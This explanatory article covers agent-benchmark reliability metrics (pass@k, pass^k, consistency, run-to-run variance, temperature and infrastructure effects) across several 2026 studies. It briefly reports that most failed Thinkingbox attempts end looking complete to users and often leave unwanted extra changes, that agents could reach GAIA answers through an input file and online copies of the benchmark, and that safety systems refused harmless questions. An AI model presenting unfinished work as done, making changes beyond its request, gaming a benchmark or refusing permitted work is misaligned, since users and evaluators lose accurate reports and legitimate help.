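Sometimes one success is enough to matter. Someone who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer system should look at pass@k, because an attacker can keep trying and has to succeed only once. A low pass@1 would be falsely reassuring if failed attempts had little consequence for the attacker.

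Most work in Thinkingbox has no such checker. *One Success Isn't Reliability* examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed at least one record, received no error in its last tool response and ended the conversation normally, so the attempt would look complete to the user. Retrying can also make things worse, because 43% of the failed attempts left an unwanted extra change. The benchmark restores the records before each attempt, but a real company would have to find and undo these changes itself.

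Pass^k is a better guide when each attempt goes straight to a customer, patient or colleague. However, pass@1, not pass^k, measures how many people an agent fails. If 1,000 customers brought requests drawn evenly from the Thinkingbox tasks, GPT-6 Astra would fail about 417 of them and Kimi K3 about 426.

A company could prevent GPT-6 Astra's failures more easily than Kimi K3's. About 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts were on tasks it never passed, compared with 14% of Kimi K3's. A company using GPT-6 Astra could test it on each kind of request, automate the kinds it always passed and send the kinds it never passed to staff. With Kimi K3, most failures would be on requests it had handled correctly before, so the company would have to check nearly everything. Pass^k shows how much work an agent might do without supervision, provided that real requests are similar enough to the tested ones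 for the company to recognize them.

An agent can pass a task 20 times in a row and still fail it sometimes. If it passes 86% of the time, it has about a 5% chance of 20 straight passes. Across hundreds of tasks, some of the perfect records will be partly due to luck.

### Objections to pass^k

The choice of $k$ is arbitrary. An agent that passes each task 95% of the time has a pass^3 of 86%, a pass^8 of 66% and a pass^20 of 36%, and any of these could be its headline score. The choice can also change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.4 leads GPT-6 Astra by 7 points when $k$ is 1 and trails by 16 in the published figures when $k$ is 20. *One Success Isn't Reliability* plots both measures against $k$, so readers can find the value that suits them.

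With a large $k$, pass^k also has the same problem as all-or-nothing scoring, but across attempts instead of requirements. With 20 attempts and $k=20$, the unbiased estimate is zero for a task with 19 passes, the same as for a task with none. Reporting the number of passes on each task preserves this difference, and readers can use those numbers to calculate pass^k for whatever $k$ they need.

Both measures assume that attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that runs may share conditions such as a prompt template or cache state, and proves that this shared variation makes pass^k higher than the average success rate would imply. Suppose an agent passes a task 90% of the time on days when its tools respond quickly and 50% on slow days, and both kinds of day are equally common. Three attempts all pass 34.3% of the time if they run on unrelated days and 42.7% if they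 run on the same day, while the chance of at least one pass falls from 97.3% to 93.7%. An evaluation that runs every attempt in one afternoon may therefore overstate how consistently the agent would succeed over several months.

In Thinkingbox, the simulated user runs at a temperature of 0.3, so its replies differ between attempts, but its opening request is always worded the same way. Thinkingbox's pass^20 therefore doesn't measure whether an agent could handle the same request in different words.

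Random grading errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of correct attempts at random, a perfect agent has a pass@1 of 99% but a pass^20 of 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If the grader instead wrongly fails every attempt at the same 1% of tasks, both scores are 99%. Random wrong passes similarly inflate pass@k. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts at random, an agent that never completes a task has a pass@20 of 18%.

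Grading mistakes occur. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failures in *τ-bench* and traced four to the benchmark itself. A server fault has the same effect as a grading mistake when it counts against the model, as in the Thinkingbox paper.

The simulated user can cause failures too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* checked 15,000 Thinkingbox conversations for replies in which this user contradicted its instructions or the earlier conversation, or made an important claim that neither supported. AI judges flagged at least one reply in 895 conversations, about 6%. Two people who reviewed a sample confirmed only about half of the flags, and nobody knows how many of these replies caused an attempt to fail. But one such failure in 20 attempts is enough to remove a task from an agent's "always passed" count.

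A low pass^k doesn't distinguish an erratic agent from one that consistently fails. Comparing it with pass@k helps, but the gap between them can mislead when reported alone. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, reports this gap for three attempts. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54.2% and a pass^3 of 31.2%, a gap of 22.9 points. On another group of 18 tasks, the gap was zero, the best possible value, because the agent failed all 54 attempts.

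*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency from ability by comparing the variation between attempts with the largest variation possible at the same accuracy. By this standard, model C is perfectly consistent, and D is as inconsistent as a model with 50% accuracy can be. A model that passed only 10% of the items, but the same items on every attempt, would be as consistent as C.

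Retries also help less when an agent fails consistently. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that agents tend to give the same wrong answer when they retry a task, and that models from competing developers fail the same tasks in the same way. Toloka helped build the Thinkingbox tasks and has a commercial interest in such findings, but GPT-6 Astra failed 147 tasks 20 times each, which fits the first finding. Kimi K3 passed most of those tasks at least once, which counts against the second.

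## Reliability on reworded questions and long tasks

Pass^k measures whether a model gets the same item right every time, but users rarely send exactly the same request twice. They reword it, change a detail, or ask for something that takes many more steps. Several studies from 2026 therefore test reliability on related questions and longer tasks.

### Four versions of an easy question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. The benchmark, which Google released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts. More than half of the prompts include an image. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another family, every prompt shows multicolored writing and asks for the colors of certain letters, such as the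 third letter of each word on a neon sign. The four prompts in each family test the same skill, but their wording, pictures and answers can differ.

Eighteen models attempted each prompt six times without tools. The main measure, *family pass^4*, is the probability that a model passes four attempts at each of the four prompts, 16 attempts in all. If a model passes $c_j$ of its six attempts at prompt $j$, its score for the family is

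$$\text{family pass}^4=\prod_{j=1}^{4}\frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}},$$

which is the unbiased estimate of pass^4 for each prompt, multiplied across the family. A model that passes all 24 attempts scores 1. A single failure lowers the score to 1/3, and a second failure on the same prompt lowers it to 1/15. With three failures on one prompt, the score is zero regardless of the other prompts.

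The top five models have a pass@1 of 96% to 98% but average 85.8% on family pass^4. The table compares the measured scores of seven models with two predictions. The first assumes that all 16 attempts are independent and that the chance of passing each one equals pass@1. The second uses each model's measured pass^4 on single prompts and treats only the four prompts as independent.

| Model | pass@1 | All 16 attempts independent | Only the prompts independent | Measured family pass^4 |
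|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 53% | 77% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the first prediction is 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, but the measured score is 92.4%. Extra attempts rarely help, since its pass@4 on single prompts is 97.9%, hardly above its pass@1. About 11 of the 544 prompts account for nearly all its failures, so fewer families contain a failure than if the failures were scattered. This concentration explains most of the gap, and the last two percentage points come from families in which it failed more than one prompt.

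Other models fail more erratically. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from prompts that it passed on some attempts.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these questions, it is rarely because they lack the ability. They point out that the top models pass at least one of 16 attempts in almost every family. This is a weak test, because a model can meet it by passing the easiest prompt in a family once. GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly fails the same few prompts, which looks more like inability than inconsistency.

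The four prompts in a family may also differ in difficulty. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and different models often failed the same one. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. Models failed that prompt in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three in 11 of 324 attempts combined. It was evidently much harder for the models, although reviewers had judged all four prompts logically equivalent. A low family score may therefore reflect one hard prompt rather than sensitivity to small changes.

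### What the family score counts as failure

In 40% of the cases where a model gave a wrong answer to a prompt, an AI judge found that the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A second AI judge put the share at 32%. One such error in 24 attempts lowers a model's score for the family by two thirds.

Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped little with these. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

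Refusals also lower scores more under the family measure. Safety systems blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues count these as failures because the questions are harmless. If they counted every refusal, technical error and answer cut off by a length limit as correct, three pairs of models next to each other in the ranking would swap places.

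Family pass^4 widens the gaps between models but hardly changes their order. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 on family pass^4. Gemini 4 Carbon is half a point behind GPT-6.1 Sol on pass@1 but 1.4 points ahead on family pass^4, because its failures are concentrated in fewer families. Each of those family scores is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the change in order is not evidence that Gemini is more reliable. Only one other pair among the 18 models switches order, by an even smaller margin.

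The scores are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that models had failed. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it in four attempts, and kept a variation only if at least one of seven did. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after this selection, but they may share weaknesses with the models used for it.

How people would score on the family measure is also unknown. Four people answered the original prompt in each family, and the researchers kept only families where at least three got it right. Even on those prompts, people were right 90.8% of the time, slightly below the pass@1 of each of the top 12 models on the full benchmark. If people's errors were independent, they would pass 16 attempts in a row only 21% of the time. Their errors would probably cluster too, but nobody has tested people on repeated attempts or on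 the other versions of the prompts.

### Four dimensions of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tests rewording as one of several kinds of disturbance. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions, and similar costs |
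| Robustness | How much accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than failures (discrimination), and the Brier score, which reflects both |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

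The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. Safety stays separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The study covers 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the setting was available. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers excluded the other 24 airline tasks because of errors. To test robustness, they had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data. Each agent also rated its confidence after finishing a task.

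Reliability rose much less than accuracy over the 24 months of model releases. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy in Princeton's table ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than earlier models but no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

The two scales aren't directly comparable, however, because weak agents already have high reliability scores. An agent that fails every task, for example, is perfectly consistent. The highest accuracy score in the table closes 76% of the gap between the lowest accuracy score and a perfect one, while the highest reliability score closes 58% of the equivalent gap, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

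Agents handled technical faults better than reworded instructions. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the agent with the highest reliability solved 68.5% of the tasks. It kept 99% of that accuracy when tools failed but only 77% when the instructions were reworded, which implies it solved about 53% of the reworded tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests that a different wording can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search. Most leading agents lost little accuracy on reworded τ-bench tasks, which allow fewer actions.

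Progress on the other dimensions was uneven. Recent agents are better at estimating their overall success rate, but they haven't clearly improved at telling which individual tasks they got wrong. They also break fewer rules, and the most common violations are still incorrect charges and refunds.

All these results come from runs at temperature 0, which removes a major source of randomness, so agents may be less consistent at the settings people normally use. Princeton researchers also found that agents could reach GAIA's answers through an input file and online copies of the benchmark. They closed these routes before publishing the final results.

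### Separating consistency from accuracy

To measure outcome consistency, the study starts from the variance of a pass/fail result, which is $p(1-p)$ for a success probability of $p$ and can't exceed 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{p(1-p)}{0.25}=(2p-1)^2 .$$

The researchers apply this formula to each task's observed pass rate and average the results. A task scores 1 if an agent passes all five runs or fails all five, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, and Princeton corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

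Outcome consistency is closely related to pass^2. If each task's true success probability were known, the average over all tasks would be

$$\text{outcome consistency}=1-4\,(\text{pass@1}-\text{pass}^2).$$

With only five runs per task, however, a model with a 50% chance of passing each task on any run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because on some tasks four or all five runs would have the same result by chance.

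Consistency under this formula still depends partly on accuracy. At an accuracy of $m$, the lowest possible consistency is $(2m-1)^2$, so a model with 95% accuracy must have a consistency of at least 0.81, while a model with 50% accuracy can have any consistency from 0 to 1. A very inaccurate model must be fairly consistent too, since it nearly always fails. Princeton's table fits this pattern. The five most consistent agents are the four most accurate and the least accurate, and the least consistent agent has an accuracy of 50.3%.

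This may help explain why Princeton's current findings page reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Princeton's own explanation is that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task.

### Longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) examined how success changes with task length. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and divided them into four groups by how long they would take a person. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two kinds of agent software, for 23,392 completed attempts. The table shows results for the simpler software, which has no memory feature, and includes scores that give weighted partial credit for the parts of each task.

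| Time for a person | Average pass@1 | Partial credit, software | Partial credit, web research | Partial credit, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Performance fell sharply on longer software tasks but hardly at all on longer document tasks. One reason is that the time a task takes a person poorly predicts how many steps it takes an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

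Khanal and colleagues define "reliability decay" as a fall in pass^k, but their published curves plot pass@1. The curves therefore show that agents are less likely to complete longer tasks, not that they become less consistent from one attempt to the next.

They also claim that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. If a long task is like four short ones in a row and an agent passes each with probability $p$, then by the product rule it should pass the long task with probability $p^4$. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks, which predicts 33% for tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, but it passed only 22.2% of those. DeepSeek V3 passed 92.9% of the shortest tasks, which predicts about 74% for the longer ones, and it passed 84.8%. Eight of the ten models did better than this calculation predicts. Using a factor of four also favors the claim, because the longer tasks take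 a person at least six times as long, and a higher factor would lower the predictions further.

Khanal and colleagues attribute the steep falls in success to errors that cluster, because an agent that goes wrong tends to stay wrong. But for a given error rate per step, clustering makes success fall more slowly as tasks get longer. If each of two steps fails 10% of the time, an agent completes both 81% of the time when the failures are independent and 90% of the time when they always occur together. For success to fall faster than it would with independent errors, later steps must be harder even when the earlier ones went well, perhaps because the agent has more to keep track of.

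Their advice to split long tasks into short ones has a similar problem. DeepSeek V3 would complete four independent short tasks in a row only about 74% of the time, less often than it completed the longer tasks whole. Splitting a task helps if someone checks each part and has the agent redo the ones that fail.

A memory feature that let agents save notes and keep them in view at every step didn't help either. None of the ten models improved on tasks of 30 minutes or more, and Kimi K2.5's partial credit fell from 0.85 to 0.71.

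The study also reports "meltdowns", in which an agent's behavior becomes incoherent. DeepSeek V3, one of the best performers, had the highest rate, 19% on the longest tasks. But the detector can flag a meltdown only if the agent's last five tool calls include at least four different tools. It can therefore flag a sensible mix of tools, and it misses an agent that keeps repeating the same call.

### How much accuracy explains

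*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that reliability should be measured separately because high capability ensures it only near perfect accuracy, which agents are still far from reaching. The case for separate measurement is weaker than this suggests, because accuracy closely predicts several of the reliability results.

Khanal and colleagues calculate the ratio of the variance in results on tasks longer than 30 minutes to the variance on shorter ones. This ratio is high for strong models and low for weak ones, which they present as a new finding. But accuracy alone gives almost the same ratios, because the variance of a pass/fail result depends only on the pass rate.

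| Model | Pass rate, shorter tasks | Pass rate, longer tasks | Ratio predicted from accuracy | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.2 | 2.49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.3 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.3 | 0.26 |

Princeton's overall reliability score also correlates strongly with accuracy, at about 0.92 across the 15 agents in its table. Accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability but only 0.43 with outcome consistency and 0.31 with robustness. The predictability figure is high partly because of how the Brier score works. For an agent that is always 100% confident, the study's version of the score equals the agent's accuracy.

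Lower accuracy leaves more room for differences in how failures are distributed. If attempts at each prompt are independent, a model with 97.8% pass@1 on *Humanity's First Exam* could have a family pass^4 anywhere from 69% to 98%. The score is lowest when failures are spread evenly across families but confined to one prompt in each, and highest when they are confined to a few families in which every attempt fails. At 99.9% pass@1, the range narrows to between 98.4% and 99.9%. Thinkingbox found such a difference at lower accuracy, where GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 had nearly the same pass@1 but very different pass^20 scores.

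A more accurate agent can be less consistent. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy and a reliability of 0.79 on GAIA. Another agent on the same benchmark has 25.7% accuracy but a reliability of 0.82, mainly because its results vary less from run to run. Few people would prefer the second agent, since much of its consistency comes from failing the same tasks every time, so reliability should be reported together with accuracy.

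Accuracy on short tasks can also be a poor guide to accuracy on long ones. In *Beyond pass@1*, Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B passed similar shares of the shortest tasks (75.8% and 74.7%), but 34.3% and 54.5% of the longest. Someone choosing between them for long tasks could see this difference from pass@1 scores on tasks of the right length, without a new measure of reliability.

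## How sampling settings and the number of runs move rankings

When people choose between two models by pass@1, the deciding gap is often one to three points. The same model's score can change by that much if someone reruns the benchmark, changes the temperature or uses a bigger computer.

### Which items, and which attempts

A pass@1 score is uncertain for two reasons. The benchmark's makers could have picked other items of the same kind, and the model could have made other attempts at the items they did pick. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. For $M$ items with $N$ independent attempts at each, the variance of the score is

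$$\text{Var}=\frac{1}{M}\left(v+\frac{w}{N}\right),\qquad w=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho_i(1-\rho_i),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the success probabilities $\rho_i$ across items, and $w$ is the average variance of a single attempt within an item. With one attempt per item, $v$ and $w$ add up to $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is pass@1. The standard error of a single run therefore depends only on the accuracy and the number of items. At 50% accuracy it is 2.2 points with 500 items and 9.1 points with 30.

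Repeated runs vary less than this because every run uses the same items, so only $w$ contributes to the variation. Suppose Model C always passes the same half of the items, while Model D passes each item half the time. On 500 items, C scores exactly 50% in every run, while D's scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. A single run has a standard error of 2.2 points for either model, but C's comes entirely from the choice of items. Averaging ten runs reduces D's standard error to 0.7 points and leaves C's unchanged.

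Real models fall in between. Wang finds that the success probabilities often follow a curve (a beta distribution with parameters $m$ and $1-m$) for which $v$ and $w$ are equal. The standard deviation between runs is then about 71% of the single-run standard error. At 50% accuracy this gives, in percentage points:

| Items | Standard error, one run | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error, ten runs | Standard error, unlimited runs |
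|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.5 |

The last column is a lower limit that can be reduced only by adding items. If new items cost no more than old ones, a fixed number of attempts is always better spent on new items, because $w/(MN)$ stays the same and $v/M$ falls. Under the table's assumptions, 500 attempts have a standard error of 2.2 points when they cover 500 items once and 5.2 points when they cover 50 items ten times.

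The choice of items matters to most people who read a coding benchmark, because they want to know how well a model will do on other code. It doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the items in the test, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are public.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting agents' scores together with the *intraclass correlation*. In the notation above, this is $v/(v+w)$, which is 1 for Model C, 0 for Model D and 0.5 under Wang's curve. A low value means extra runs will help a lot.

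A model's average score can stay steady across runs while its results on many individual questions change. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a set of 200 questions for agents that use a geochemistry simulator, reports four runs of GPT-5.1. The model passed 42 questions every time, failed 40 every time and had mixed results on the other 118. The scores had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. If attempts are independent, the true standard deviation for 200 questions can't be above 3.5 points, so either the four runs varied widely by chance or something that changed between them affected many questions at once.

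### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest direct measurement of run-to-run variation in coding agents. They tested three open models with two kinds of agent software, at the temperature each model's developers recommend and at temperature 0. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts, 25.6 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls. In one set of ten runs, DeepSWE-preview scored between 28.8% and 32.4%.

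The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 points for the steadiest combination and 6.0 for the least steady. The agents' standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The median was 1.5, about what Wang's curve predicts for a model that passes a third of 500 tasks.

At temperature 0, scores showed no sign of the stability that people expect from greedy decoding. None of the six pairings of model and software had a smaller standard deviation at temperature 0 than at the recommended setting, and four had a larger one. The coding model Devstral-2 had the widest range, from 60.6% to 66.6%, at temperature 0. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases may be chance.

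Bjarnason and colleagues traced the variation to the start of an attempt. When they ran DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, their own simple software, the median first difference between two attempts came at the fifth token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, handles lists of pages. Two attempts at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. In one, the model then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and passed.

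Temperature also changed the ranking. The table shows the results with the other software, R2E-Gym.

| Model | Recommended temperature | Mean score (range) | Mean score at temperature 0 (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 34.9% (32.2–37.0) | 35.4% (32.0–37.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 34.4% (31.6–37.0) | 19.2% (17.0–21.6) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 23.9% (21.4–26.4) | 22.3% (19.8–25.2) |

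DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training on coding. It leads Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures but trails it by 3.1 points at temperature 0. The second gap is about four times its standard error over repeated runs, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview stayed ahead of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, even though its score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Setting every model to temperature 0 for fairness would have greatly lowered DeepSWE-preview's score while barely changing those of the other two models.

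The software mattered even more for Devstral-2, which scored 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym.

Because results vary between runs, a model's score depends on how repeated attempts are counted. DeepSWE-preview, run with R2E-Gym at temperature 1, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The corresponding figures for Devstral-2 with nano-agent were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. Bjarnason and colleagues take Devstral-2's narrower gaps as a sign that stronger models are more consistent. But Devstral-2 also had the study's largest gain from retries, 24.9 points, when run with R2E-Gym at temperature 0, so consistency must depend on the software as well as the model.

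### How often the wrong agent wins

Suppose two agents would score 31% and 33% on a benchmark if they ran it forever, and single runs of each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt{2}$, or 2.1 points, so the weaker agent comes out ahead with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-2}{2.12}\right)\approx 0.17,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. That is about one time in six. With five runs of each agent it is about one time in 57.

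Two equally good agents will also differ by two points or more in about a third of such comparisons, and researchers could easily report such a gap as an improvement. Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview are half a point apart in the table above. With a single run of each agent, a pair that close would appear in reverse order about four times in ten.

### Bigger computers and different software

Some differences in score don't shrink however many times an evaluator repeats the run. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to carry out by typing commands into a computer, where they may install software, compile programs or train small models. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran version 2.0 of the benchmark under six resource settings, from the exact allowance specified for each task up to no limit, and kept everything else the same. The score was 6 points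 higher with the most resources than with the least, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

This is partly because agents crash when they run out of memory. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts at the strict setting to 2.1% at three times the specified resources and 0.5% with no limit. But the score didn't clearly change between the strict setting and three times the resources, even though most of the errors went away. Many of the attempts that avoided these errors must have failed anyway. The score rose mainly above that level, probably because more resources let an agent use approaches that it couldn't otherwise run.

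A tight limit tests whether an agent can work efficiently, and a loose one tests whether it can solve the task at all. Both are reasonable to measure, but one developer's tight-limit score is not comparable with another's loose-limit score. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead under 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

The benchmark's maintainers have since acted on this. In May 2026 they released version 2.1, which corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. According to Snorkel AI, a data company that publishes a copy of the leaderboard, some of those tasks had resource limits too tight for valid solutions to finish. For version 4.0, the maintainers used Anthropic's method. They ran tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose a setting that doesn't affect the results. Each task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Any change to an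 agent's resources requires everyone to rerun.

Agent software has a similar effect. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tried to reproduce OpenAI's published score of 57.7% for GPT-5.4. It got 54.7% with OpenAI's own Codex software and 50.5% with Terminus 2, which gives the model only a command line. Two smaller models swapped places. GPT-5.4 mini led GPT-5.4 nano by 38.3% to 37.4% with Terminus 2 but trailed it by 50.7% to 52.1% with Codex. Noise could explain both margins, but not the 12 to 15 points that each model gained from switching to Codex.

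### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can allow for such differences only if they know about them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model were about ten points apart. The reports used different agent software, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which figure to cite.

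They then examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks without agents, along with the public code. They gave each paper separate scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it described the benchmark version, the agent software, the sampling settings, the cost, and the kinds of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models, and none identified the software environment precisely enough for a later reader to be sure of recovering it. Only two of the twelve papers got full marks for sampling settings, which include the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

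The agent papers scored higher on describing their agent software than on the other requirements, so leaving that requirement out would lower their average slightly, to 0.36. This contradicts Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion that the agent papers' average is lower partly because only those papers had to meet this requirement.

The audit is a small pilot by one auditor, and some marks could have been different. It gave the SWE-bench paper 0.5 for sampling settings, although the paper states that it used greedy decoding with one solution per task, which appears to meet the written standard. AgentBench got 1 for much the same information. The audit also covers papers that introduce benchmarks, whereas most scores that people argue about come from later papers and product announcements. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the coding scores published with several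 major releases in one week of September 2026 came with very little information about the software, prompts or sampling used to produce them.

### Higher scores under the same name

Several reporting choices raise a score without changing the model, and a table that labels the score only "pass@1" or "accuracy" doesn't show any of them.

Reporting the best score from several temperatures inflates the result. If a developer runs five equally good temperatures once each, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. With ten temperatures, it will be about 2.3 points too high. The same applies to picking the best of ten prompts or ten saved copies of a model. Choosing the best temperature is legitimate, since users would want it too, but the published score should come from a fresh run at that setting or,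 better, from items that were not used to choose it.

Majority voting, in which the model answers a question many times and submits its most common answer, also changes scores. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability $\rho$. The majority of three attempts is right with probability $3\rho^2-2\rho^3$, so voting raises 0.6 to about 0.65 and lowers 0.4 to about 0.35. Voting helps much more when wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer can win with far less than half of the votes. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that an early version of the model scored 71.0% on a mathematics contest, and 86.7% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. The paper labels the two figures separately, but a reader who saw only the second, under the heading "accuracy", might mistake it for the chance that one answer is right.

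Developers can also generate several attempts and have a program or another model choose one to submit. The score then falls between pass@1 (if the choice is no better than random) and pass@k (if the choice is perfect). For DeepSWE-preview with five attempts, the range is 34.4% to 52.9%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that two papers can report the same accuracy even though one used many times more tokens.

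A score from a single run is no higher on average than a mean of ten runs, but it is noisier, so models with fewer runs are over-represented at the top and bottom of any long ranking. For pass@k, the noise also depends on $k$. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), which compares models that generate text by diffusion, uses 128 attempts per problem for one model and 32 for another. It reports the largest possible margin of error for each, which is good practice, although the margins cover only the choice of attempts, not the choice of problems.

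### Averaging over runs

The simplest remedy is to run the benchmark several times and average. To detect a true difference $\delta$ between two agents whose runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an evaluator needs about

$$N=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is a *power analysis*, and the formula reproduces the table that Bjarnason and colleagues publish. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a 5-point difference takes 2 runs of each agent, a 2-point difference takes 9 and a 1-point difference takes 36.

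Each of their runs used about 213 million tokens, so running two agents 9 times each would take 3.8 billion tokens, and 36 times each would take 15 billion. Commercial evaluations use fewer runs. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page, for example, averages results over three attempts at each task, on benchmarks of 66 to 132 tasks.

The formula assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which held well enough in 11 of the 12 combinations, and that the evaluator already knows $\sigma$. Wang shows that calculating the variance of the attempts at each item and averaging over items gives a better estimate of $\sigma$ than comparing the totals of a few runs, because it uses far more of the data. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, this estimate was about 500 times less variable than the one from run totals.

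More seriously, the formula treats the items as fixed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that an evaluation has two budgets, items and attempts per item, and that a table of required sample sizes usually covers only one. Thirty-six runs might establish that one agent is a point better on these 500 tasks without showing whether it would be better on another 500.

### Comparing on the same items

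Pairing reduces the uncertainty from the choice of items, and it needs no extra attempts. If two models attempt the same items, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With $N$ attempts per item by each model,

$$\text{Var}(A-B)=\frac{1}{M}\left(\text{Var}_i(\rho_i^A-\rho_i^B)+\frac{w_A+w_B}{N}\right).$$

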